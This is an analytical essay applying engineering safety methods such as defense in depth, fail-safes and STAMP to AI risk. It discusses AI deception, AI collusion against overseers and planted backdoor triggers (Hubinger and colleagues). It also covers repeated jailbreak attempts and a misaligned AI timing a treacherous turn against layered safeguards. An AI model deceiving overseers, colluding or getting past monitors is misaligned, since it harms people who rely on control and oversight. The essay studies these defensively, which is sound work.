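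The chemical industry developed the idea of inherently safe design most fully. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, summed it up in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak". Engineers now usually distinguish four methods: using less of a dangerous substance, substituting a safer one, using it in a milder form, and simplifying the plant. The US National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes the industry's growing effort to eliminate hazards and suggests that other technologies could learn from it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists inherently safe elements, along with safeguards and predictable human interaction, among the ways engineers design safe systems.

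Neither AI list includes inherently safe design, although the works containing the lists discuss it elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention using less dangerous chemicals when they explain the risk equation. The textbook says that using fewer autonomous weapons might work better than adding many safeguards against losing control of them. It also recommends research on "machine unlearning", which aims to delete specific dangerous abilities from a model. For negative feedback, it cites a 2017 work by E. Marsden subtitled "Inherent safety, designed in". The omission still matters because a designer following either list will consider how to constrain a hazardous system without first having to ask whether the hazard is necessary.

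Replacing hydrogen with helium removes the fire hazard because helium cannot burn, no matter what anyone does with it. An aligned AI would not try to cause harm, but if it can design a pathogen, it keeps that ability, and its safety depends on its tendencies remaining good and on nobody changing them. Unlearning is closer to replacing the hydrogen, provided that it removes the knowledge and does not merely stop the model from displaying it.

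Varshney and Alemzadeh propose another version of inherently safe design for machine learning, which uses only models that people can understand and only inputs that cause the outcome. A designer could then find and remove a rule that reflects a quirk in the data, even if the model lost some accuracy. They exclude explanations that researchers produce afterwards for a model too complex to read, because such an explanation is not the rule that the model uses. By this standard, most research on the transparency of large AI models is not inherently safe design, because it may help people inspect the hazard but does not remove it.

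The simplest way to remove the hazard is not to build the system. A chemical company that stops storing a poison protects the people living near its plant, whatever its competitors do. An AI developer that abandons a dangerous project protects people less if a rival builds the same system and its effects reach everyone. That possibility is a reason for agreements between developers or governments, and it makes abandoning a project a harder decision than the engineering examples suggest.

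Building a narrower system is less drastic. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins cannot take over a power grid, though someone might misuse its predictions. But in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the engineer George Pappas observes that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates to make it safe enough, while machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere. A company that wants to sell a system able to do any office job can't give up generality the way an airship designer can give up hydrogen, because the product depends on it.

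The third option is to keep broad knowledge but remove agency, the pursuit of goals through action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than act in it. Its two main parts are one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to represent their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't rely on one explanation when several fit. If the design worked, the system would have no goal that could lead it to deceive people or seek power.

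The proposal by Bengio and colleagues is an example of inherently safe design because it tries to eliminate a specific hazard at its source. Other hazards remain. A malicious user could ask for dangerous knowledge, and someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. It is also uncertain whether training a very capable system to predict accurately would reliably leave it without goals of its own.

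Bengio and colleagues also suggest that Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It would then be a safeguard against a hazard that somebody had decided to keep, like a much better system for preventing sparks in an airship that still contained hydrogen.

### A safe state for an agent that others depend on

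If the hazard remains, designers need to decide what happens when the system fails. An elevator's brakes are a fail-safe. Tension in the cables holds them open, so if the cables break, the brakes clamp onto the rails and stop the cabin. The textbook suggests that an AI system could stop acting when its confidence in its decisions becomes too low or the estimated chance of harm too high, and that operators could have a switch to turn off every copy of the system. These proposals all assume that stopping is safe, as it is for an elevator cabin.

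Stopping is often safe for a chatbot, but it can cause harm when people depend on an agent's work. Suppose an agent orders medicines for a hospital, and the staff who used to do so have moved to other jobs. If the agent stops, patients may go without treatment. An agent that stops halfway through transferring a bank's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Nuclear reactors pose a similar problem. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as they were supposed to, but the fuel kept producing heat and melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

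For such an agent, the safe state is a handover. The agent might complete or undo its current step, continue only the essential orders under fixed rules, and pass the rest to people who can do the work. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that human intervention suits only applications with enough time for it. When decisions take milliseconds, the only option is a mechanism that stops operations in a reasonable way. The handover also requires people who still have the necessary skills. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe "enfeeblement", in which people delegate so much to machines that they lose their know-how and become dependent. As that happens, handing over gradually stops being safe, even if the off-switch still works. Operators may also hesitate to use a switch if doing so would cause serious harm.

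Another weakness is that a fail-safe triggered by low confidence can miss strange cases. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, is usually least confident about cases near the boundary between two categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this is sensible where the training data contain many similar cases. In regions with no such data, the boundary's position depends mostly on the model's built-in assumptions, so a strange case may lie far from the boundary and receive a confident answer that means very little. They recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, however confident the model appears.

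An elevator brake engages because the cable has failed, while a kill switch does nothing until somebody notices the problem and acts. A better model for AI is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver lets go. An agent's permissions could expire every few hours unless a person renewed them, so that the agent would hand over control if nobody was paying attention. The designers would still have to make sure that the agent could not renew the permissions itself, and that the person didn't start approving them out of habit.

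### A second copy of the same model

Developers can add redundancy to an AI system by running copies of the model, which cost almost nothing beyond the computing power they use. If one data center loses power, a copy in another can take over, just as a handbrake can replace a broken foot brake. Copies offer much less protection against bad decisions, because they have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots.

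Suppose a model always gets the same 8% of tasks wrong because of gaps in its training, and makes a random slip on one in fifty of the rest. Its total error rate is about 9.8%. If a second copy does every task independently, both copies are wrong on about 8.04% of tasks. Comparing their answers reveals nearly all the random slips, because the answers disagree and a person can investigate, but it reveals none of the errors that come from training. If the two models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 1% of tasks.

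The failures that matter most for existential risk are likely to be ones that copies of a model share. An input that tricks the first copy will probably trick the second. If training has given the model a hidden goal, both copies have it, and the one assigned to check the other's work might let a harmful action pass. A company that has one copy write a program and another approve it has formally separated the duties, but effectively the same system performs both.

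The second copy can still be useful if it does a different job with different information. A developer could tell it to look for faults instead of repeating the task, and show it the agent's actions without the conversation that led to them, so that the same misleading message could not reach both. A different model would be better, although models from separate companies may have learned from much of the same data. Redundancy can also cause problems. According to the textbook, operators may not know which of two monitoring systems to believe when they disagree, and a diligent person may become less careful when a machine seems to be handling part of the job. With two copies of one model, staff may relax most when the copies agree, even though agreement does not rule out errors from training, which both copies share.

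## Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defense in depth uses several layers of protection against an accident, so that the failure of one layer does not cause the accident. Unlike redundant parts, such as a second copy of a model, the layers usually do different jobs, as when a filter checks the model's answers. The term comes from military strategy, and the principle became a basic rule of nuclear engineering.

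In a typical power reactor, ceramic pellets hold the radioactive fuel, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a containment building stands around the vessel. In addition to these physical layers, operators try to keep the reactor within its normal limits, instruments warn them when it leaves those limits, emergency systems cool the core, and local officials have plans to evacuate the area. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl seven years later had no comparable building.

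James Reason's Swiss cheese model illustrates defense in depth. Each slice is a defense, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people who work directly with the system, such as pilots or control room staff, and they usually take effect at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in the system, sometimes for years before anyone notices.

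Active failures and latent conditions both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators committed an active failure when they cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the reactor had too much water. Replacing them would not have removed the latent conditions. The control room gave them a misleading picture of the reactor, and a maintenance tag covered a light that would have shown that a valve in the backup water supply was closed.

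Latent conditions also explain why holes in different slices can have the same cause. If managers cut the maintenance budget, pipes leak more often, alarms become less reliable and emergency pumps may fail to start. People who know the model only from the picture tend to miss this because the slices look like separate objects.

### Layers around an AI system

The simplest AI version of the Swiss cheese model puts most of the layers inside one company. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which updates a survey of evidence advised by experts from 30 countries, shows this version in a diagram. In the first layer, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. In the second, they add filters that check its inputs and outputs. The third layer is tools used after release, such as watermarks that help people trace AI-generated material. The last layer,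 outside the company, is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

These layers do not all protect against the same hazard. A watermark may help investigators trace a fake video, but it won't stop a model from explaining how to make a poison. A company with six safeguards may have only two against a particular hazard, so it should count its layers separately for each hazard.

AI companies have adopted both the practice of defense in depth and the term. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The measures included tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that Google DeepMind appeals to defense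 in depth in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle. They also cite the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, should be one layer of defense among several.

The 2026 edition of the international report gives more attention to the layer outside the companies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the report stresses defense in depth together with "societal resilience", which includes the ability to absorb a shock, for example with stockpiled medicines and offline backups. The report is also cautious about how much the safeguards achieve, since evidence from real-world use remains limited. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* criticizes the lack of dependable benchmarks for security managers who have to judge their exposure.

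In their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe layers of defense that are both technical and organizational. These include safety culture, red teaming (in which a team plays the attacker to find weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security, and transparency that lets outsiders oversee a company. Elsewhere they recommend safety regulation, stronger cyberdefense and international agreements, which would extend the layers from the company to society as a whole.

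In Reason's terms, poor safety culture is a latent condition that widens the holes in all the slices. A company where nobody wants to hear bad news will give its red team too little time, ignore its anomaly detector and publish as little as it can. Safety culture should therefore not be drawn as one more slice, because that suggests the others would still work if it failed.

### Three layers against extinction

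Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea on the largest scale. Their layers are prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from becoming global; and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a given risk leads to extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If these are 20%, 50% and 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction.

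Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. Because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out, a large enough budget should normally be split among all three layers, unless one of them cannot work. Once a large asteroid has struck, for example, there may be no way to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. A response would likewise be of little use against an AI system that took control within hours.

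Multiplying the factors does not require the layers to be independent, because g and e are conditional probabilities. An estimate of g should cover only catastrophes that have already got past prevention. An AI system that deceived its developers during testing is probably better than average at deceiving the people who respond, so its g is higher than for AI accidents in general.

One of their examples is an AI that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They call the final stage of this scenario an "agency risk" because the AI would be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans. A remote shelter might protect people from a virus but not from an AI that was looking for them.

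Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss "risk factors", which weaken the defenses but would not cause extinction themselves. They play the same role as Reason's latent conditions. Regional wars are one example, since they make global cooperation harder. If a war raised each of the three probabilities above by half, to 30%, 75% and 15%, the probability of extinction would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. The calculation leaves out interactions between layers, a limitation Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. In a pandemic, for instance, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

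### How much the layers add

The case for many layers is that the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent and an accident requires all ten, its probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten techniques fail together, so the probability is still 0.1 and nine of the techniques add no protection.

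Real systems lie between these extremes. Engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause failures, in which several defenses fail for one shared reason, with a simple approximation. Let p be the probability that a single layer fails, n the number of layers, and β the share of failures that have a cause common to all the layers. The probability that all of them fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

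The first term covers shared causes, which defeat every layer at once. The second covers the remaining failures, which defeat every layer only if they coincide by chance. The table uses p = 0.1 and compares independent layers with layers for which β = 0.05.

| Layers | Independent | 5% of failures shared | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
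| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

With three layers, a small share of common causes makes an accident about six times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently. With ten layers, it makes an accident about 50 million times as likely, reducing reliability from ten nines to 2.3.

Under this formula, a company that already has a few layers gains more by making them different from one another than by adding more. The probability can't fall below βp, which is 0.005 here, however many layers the company adds. Going from three layers to ten reduces it only from about 0.0059 to 0.0050. Keeping three layers but making them different enough to halve β reduces it to about 0.0034.

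Engineers can estimate β from records of failures in similar equipment. Nobody has such records for AI safeguards, so 0.05 is only an illustration. The real figure could be much higher if a company builds a filter from the same model it is meant to check, trains both on similar data, has the same contractor test both, and rushes both to meet one launch date. A single cause can defeat a whole set of backups, as happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's more than a dozen emergency generators.

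### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask how much of this overlap exists among seven techniques for aligning AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using human ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces these with ratings from an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Scientist AI, described earlier, is a proposed system without goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, uses the combined result to train a stronger AI, and repeats the process.

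They then consider seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that create a non-negligible chance that a technique won't provide safety:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities reach an extreme level or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another against the people overseeing them.
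- Narrow training on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas ("emergent misalignment").
- Judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Models behave well in training but generalize from it in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai decide which conditions would defeat each technique by working out what the technique relies on and consulting existing research. RLHF, for example, relies on people recognizing good answers, so it will fail once a model's answers are too advanced for them to assess. Collusion between AIs does not threaten it, because people provide the ratings. In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

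| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
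| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques are the cheapest and have almost the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that a developer who relied on these alone would run a high risk, because together they would protect much less than their number suggests. Bad generalization is one of the most urgent subjects for research because every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to it.

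They also recommend favoring research on techniques that fail in different conditions, even if each is less reliable on its own. For example, if a developer already has a layer that fails 10% of the time, adding an independent layer that fails 20% of the time reduces the joint failure rate to 2%, while adding one that fails 10% of the time, on exactly the same occasions as the first, leaves it at 10%.

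Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these techniques have the fewest failure modes. Private companies probably won't accept the high cost, so publicly funded projects may have to develop them. Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since bad generalization is the only failure mode clearly listed for both in the table.

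However, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion in their table, while they write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Their discussion of the results matches the text on deception, since it exempts only debate and Scientist AI from that weakness. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two. That is more than representation engineering has, so iterated amplification would no longer be one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes.

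The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The table lists the effect of capability jumps on Scientist AI as unclear, but the text counts them as a failure mode. For representation engineering, both the table and the detailed analysis include bad generalization, but the later discussion describes early deception as its only weakness. These inconsistencies don't affect the finding that the three cheap techniques overlap, but they do affect the recommendations about what to develop next.

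The proposed pair also provides little defense in depth, because in almost all of the seven conditions, at most one of the techniques clearly works. According to the table, only representation engineering still works when capabilities jump or AIs collude, and only debate works when models deceive early. The two techniques cover each other's gaps, but to withstand the loss of either, the developer would need a third technique that fails in different conditions from both.

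The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. A "yes" in the table doesn't show how likely a technique is to fail in that condition, so nobody can use these entries to calculate β. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which may fail for different reasons and which Dung and Mai recommend as further layers. Developers also may not be able to combine all seven techniques. Scientist AI needs a new way of building and training models, and researchers don't yet know whether it would work with current methods. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alternatives of this kind in reserve, in case the usual training starts to produce models that resist being shut down.

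There is some experimental evidence that safety training methods can share a weakness. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and training against attacks could all fail to remove this tendency, even in combination. This is only one experiment, and the fault was planted deliberately, but it shows that more training of a similar kind does not necessarily add a layer of defense.

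### An adversary who looks for the holes

The Swiss cheese model suits hazards that meet the layers of defense at random, such as a storm hitting a levee. An attacker can study a defense, try something else when an attempt fails, and use the first hole she finds. Developers may therefore learn little about how a safeguard will perform against an attacker from how often it fails with ordinary users.

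Repeated attempts can make a defense much weaker than its success rate against a single attempt suggests. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time together have three nines of reliability, like the self-driving car in the earlier example, but someone who makes a thousand unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time with one common type of attack on AI models, although the rate has been falling. If the ten tries were independent, a defense that stops about 93% of individual attempts would produce that result.

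Defenders can reply that every layer requires more skill and time from the attacker, and that each failed attempt may expose her. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and a 5% chance of getting her permanently excluded, her chance of succeeding before she is excluded is only about 2%, however many times she tries. Most people who might misuse a model are not experts, and a moderate obstacle may make them give up.

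How well this reply works depends on whether the defender can limit the number of attempts. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and ban users who misuse it, though a banned user may return under another name. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run and alter a copy out of its sight. Bengio and colleagues also cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them. If that trend continues, developers will need to keep improving their layers just to keep attacks as difficult as they are now.

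A misaligned AI planning a treacherous turn might know the safeguards well, perhaps from having helped to write them, and would lose little by waiting. But it may get only one attempt, because a failure could lead its operators to shut it down. Layered safeguards help because the AI would have to defeat all of them on the first try, without the practice that a human attacker gets. This advantage depends on the operators noticing a failed attempt, recognizing it for what it is and being willing to act.

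### When a safeguard postpones the accident

Better safeguards could also make an accident worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI developers to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if a friend gives it to her, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

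Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has four premises. First, there will be a serious safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the outcome will be. Third, safety measures will, on average, make AI more powerful by the time of that first failure. Fourth, people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse. These premises imply that people should not make AI safer. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is wrong.

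An example from 2025 makes the third premise more plausible. Bioweapons tests led a company to add safeguards to a new model instead of abandoning it. In such cases, safeguards work partly like the chalk, because they make it acceptable to go on to a more capable model.

The first premise is easier to doubt. Suppose that AI development is dangerous for five years and safe afterwards. A failure in the first year does one unit of damage, and a failure in each later year does twice as much as one in the year before, reaching 16 units in the fifth. The table gives the expected damage for different yearly chances of failure, first if everyone stops development for good after one failure, and then if they continue as before.

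| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage if development stops after one failure | Expected damage if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 27.9 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the middle column, mediocre safety is the worst choice. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 90% to 30% triples the expected damage because the first failure tends to come later, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. But cutting it to 1% reduces the damage to about a quarter of its original level, since the dangerous period will probably pass without a failure. If the danger never ended and the damage kept growing, a failure would eventually be certain and their argument would be much stronger.

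Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect safety to improve faster than danger "optimists", and give three reasons to doubt them. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices ("bottlenecking"). Safety becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, danger will sometimes exceed safety.

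Defense in depth is a partial answer to bottlenecking. No single safeguard can be perfectly reliable, but several mediocre ones can be far more reliable together than any one alone. Dung and Mai cite the bottleneck argument as a reason to use more than one technique. Defense in depth fails, however, if all the safeguards depend on the same bottleneck, such as one executive who can override them. That bottleneck is a common cause, and it sets the floor βp below which additional layers can't reduce the risk.

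The right-hand column of the table shows a second way to avoid the problem. If people carry on after a failure, every failure counts, and greater safety always reduces the total. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but is obviously right. They reply that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent the later ones. Much therefore depends on whether a small AI disaster would change what people do next. Some disasters have led to strict new rules and others to only a quick repair, so neither column of the table can safely be assumed.

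Another response is to soften the fall instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same fallible people would have to carry out these measures, and that repairing harm is usually harder than causing it. They make an exception for measures that do both, like handles on the cliff that help the climber hold on and let her slow her fall. Limiting what an AI agent can access may also do both, because it blocks some harmful actions and reduces the damage from the rest.

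In the LessWrong discussion *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, one commenter objects that the paper overlooks pausing, which many people worried about existential risk consider the main safety measure. A pause keeps the climber near the ground, so the third premise doesn't apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. The argument therefore works better against safeguards that allow developers to continue than against safety measures in general. A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance the capability level at which it will stop, whatever its safeguards.

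### Accidents without a hole

Hendrycks's textbook recommends defense in depth but also describes limits of the Swiss cheese model behind it. It groups that model with the "bow tie", which puts preventive measures on one side of a dangerous event and protective measures on the other, and with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. All three are event-chain models, used to look for failed components. Investigators partly choose where the chain begins, since every cause has earlier causes.

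These models are also hard to apply to accidents in which every part works, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. An analyst could call the mismatch between the sensors and the software a hole, but she would probably find it only after the crash. With STAMP, Leveson's rival model, she would instead look for missing control over how the parts interact.

Adding one layer of defense can also weaken others. Suppose an AI company adds an excellent filter to its model. Reassured, the safety team spends less time on testing, and managers approve riskier uses. The filter works as designed, but testing and managerial approval are now weaker safeguards. Neither the picture of fixed slices nor the formula with a constant β can represent this change. To include it, an engineer would have to consider how people will respond to the new layer.

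Part of this criticism applies more to the popular picture than to Reason's theory. His latent conditions include decisions by managers and designers far from the accident, and he thought the holes could change. But diagrams of AI safeguards usually show only the slices. To use the rest of his theory, a developer would have to look for the budgets, deadlines and shared assumptions that could open holes in several slices at once.

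## Safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system

System safety treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system, which nobody can determine by examining each part separately. For example, an engineer who inspected each safeguard on its own could pass them all and miss the danger from a deadline that weakens several at once.

### What "emergent" means

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) contrasts safety with the weight of an aircraft. Engineers can find the weight by adding up the weights of the components, but they cannot add up safety this way because it arises from how the components interact with one another and with their surroundings. Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives the example of a valve. A technician can learn how reliably a valve opens by testing it on a bench, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will go into.

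Although safety is an emergent property, engineers can still take the system apart, and they can control its safety by restricting how the parts interact. In a chemical reactor that Leveson describes, the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. This rule concerns the relation between the two valves, so an inspector could not check it by looking at only one of them.

Machine learning researchers often use "emergent" for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it this way when they list "emergent functionality" among the hazards of AI. They also call safety an emergent property of a complex sociotechnical system, meaning that it depends on how the system's parts interact. The two senses are easy to confuse, but a developer could remove every surprise from a model and still not know whether it was safe to use in a hospital,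 because that also depends on the hospital's staff and procedures.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as the system. Leveson describes a system as an abstraction that people impose on the world for some purpose, so an airline and a shopkeeper can include different parts of the same airport. She argues that all useful systems are sociotechnical, but that engineers tend to draw the boundary around the machine and leave the people outside, while social scientists do the reverse. An AI company that draws the boundary around its model will likewise treat its own deadlines as part of the environment, and its safety team will have no responsibility for them.

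### STAMP, from the operator to the legislature

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with a safety constraint, a condition that the system must never violate, and ask who or what enforces it. To enforce it, a controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about the process's current state, and a model of how the process works. The model can be as simple as a thermostat's, which contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, or as complicated as an air traffic controller's.

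Many accidents happen because the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process itself. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the car deck doors were shut and left port with them open. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed the command sent to a valve, and the operators took it for the valve's actual position. Leveson lists four ways control then goes wrong. The controller may give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give the right command at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long.

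Controllers are also subject to control. In Leveson's diagram of a typical regulated industry in the United States, legislators are at the top. Below them are regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations, then company management, then project or operations managers, and finally the operators and automated controllers that act on the physical process. Laws, standards, budgets and procedures pass down, and reports of problems, audits and accidents pass up. The diagram has one hierarchy for developing the system and another for operating it, with connections between them. Leveson would rather have companies take responsibility, since they control the design directly. She does not insist on government regulation, as long as somebody is responsible for each constraint.

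People at every level need an accurate model of what they control. The US lost a Milstar satellite after someone mistyped data that the rocket's software used for steering. The developers did not catch the error, partly because each thought someone else was testing the software with the real data.

Suppose an AI company sets the constraint that an agent never run outside the company's own computers. Its staff watch the agent through logs and can revoke its access, but they might do so too late, or restore access before finding out what went wrong. Their manager relies on weekly summaries. If she believes that the staff read every log when they read only one in a hundred, she may approve a riskier use of the agent. The company would then no longer be enforcing the constraint adequately, even though the logging software was working perfectly.

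Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies these stages to the most advanced AI models. It recommends starting early, when the analysis can still influence the design, though analysts can also apply STPA to a system already in use.

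### The diagram in the 2022 paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika include a simplified control structure adapted from Leveson in their guide to analyzing existential risk. They caption it an "operational" control structure, which corresponds to one half of her diagram. The other half, development, is an important omission for their subject because an AI model acquires its tendencies during training, before anyone operates it.

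"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" uses Leveson's diagram mainly to illustrate how many factors affect safety. The accompanying text lists safety culture, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools, maintenance, the safety team's resources, the incentives in a field, the wisdom of its leaders, competitive pressure and regulation. These diffuse factors change the risk without a short causal path to a specific failure. When the paper applies its concepts to anomaly detection, it suggests that the technique could partly automate "problem reports and change reports". Both are labels on channels in the diagram, so this is one place where the paper uses the diagram's structure to explain how a technique might help.

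Elsewhere, Hendrycks and Mazeika don't carry out the analysis that the diagram is for. They state no safety constraint for an AI company, assign nobody to enforce one, and look for no unsafe control actions. This is clearest in their treatment of "leadership epistemics", meaning the awareness and wisdom of leaders. They ask only whether leaders are well informed and prudent, whereas an analyst using STAMP would ask what a particular executive needs to know to stop an unsafe release, who is supposed to tell her, and how long the message takes. A researcher can use their list as a reminder of neglected causes, but not to find which connection in a particular company is missing.

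### Why investigators shouldn't stop at a root cause

The use of diffuse factors depends on rejecting the idea that every accident has one root cause. Leveson argues against that idea with the history of the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely using an unusual technique he had practiced on his own initiative. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and it changed the door so that handlers could not force it shut. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, its floor collapsed, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered modifications that removed the hazard only after this second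 accident.

Choosing the baggage handler as the root cause gave the company a reason to stop looking for other causes. Leveson also shows that investigators can explain the link between two events in many ways. Before an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", the name of a radio beacon. She gives seven explanations for the mistake, including haste, inadequate training, a chart that did not match the computer's database, and the lack of an international standard for such databases. All seven are plausible, and an investigator who wants to prevent another crash needs all of them.

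A gas leak at the Bhopal chemical plant in India killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. Officials blamed a worker who had washed some pipes without a safety disk in place. But managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound from 11°C to 20°C, and halved the maintenance staff. Leveson concludes that something else would have caused a disaster even if the worker had inserted the disk.

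Even when an accident has no single root cause, some causes are more worth addressing than others. She cites William Haddon, an expert on injury prevention, who advised engineers to choose the measures that would prevent the most future losses, regardless of which cause had contributed most to the last one. After the Paris crash, regulators required wide-bodied jets to withstand a twenty-square-foot hole in the fuselage, which protects passengers whether a handler's error, a mechanic's error or a bomb causes the hole.

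Leveson uses the criticism to tell investigators what to look for after an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt it to tell reviewers not to demand a direct link between a piece of research and a specific future failure. Applying it to future failures loses a useful check, because nobody can confirm which diffuse factors contributed to a catastrophe that has not happened. Investigators at Bhopal could go to the plant and confirm that the refrigeration was off.

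### Drift into failure

Bhopal's safeguards deteriorated over years, so their failure on the same night was not a coincidence. Rasmussen explained such deterioration by picturing an organization inside three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload for staff, and an accident. Managers push the organization away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overwork, so together they move it toward an accident. They may work in different departments and never see how their changes combine. Rasmussen thought this migration was predictable, because people look for ways to work that take less money or effort, and therefore possible to control.

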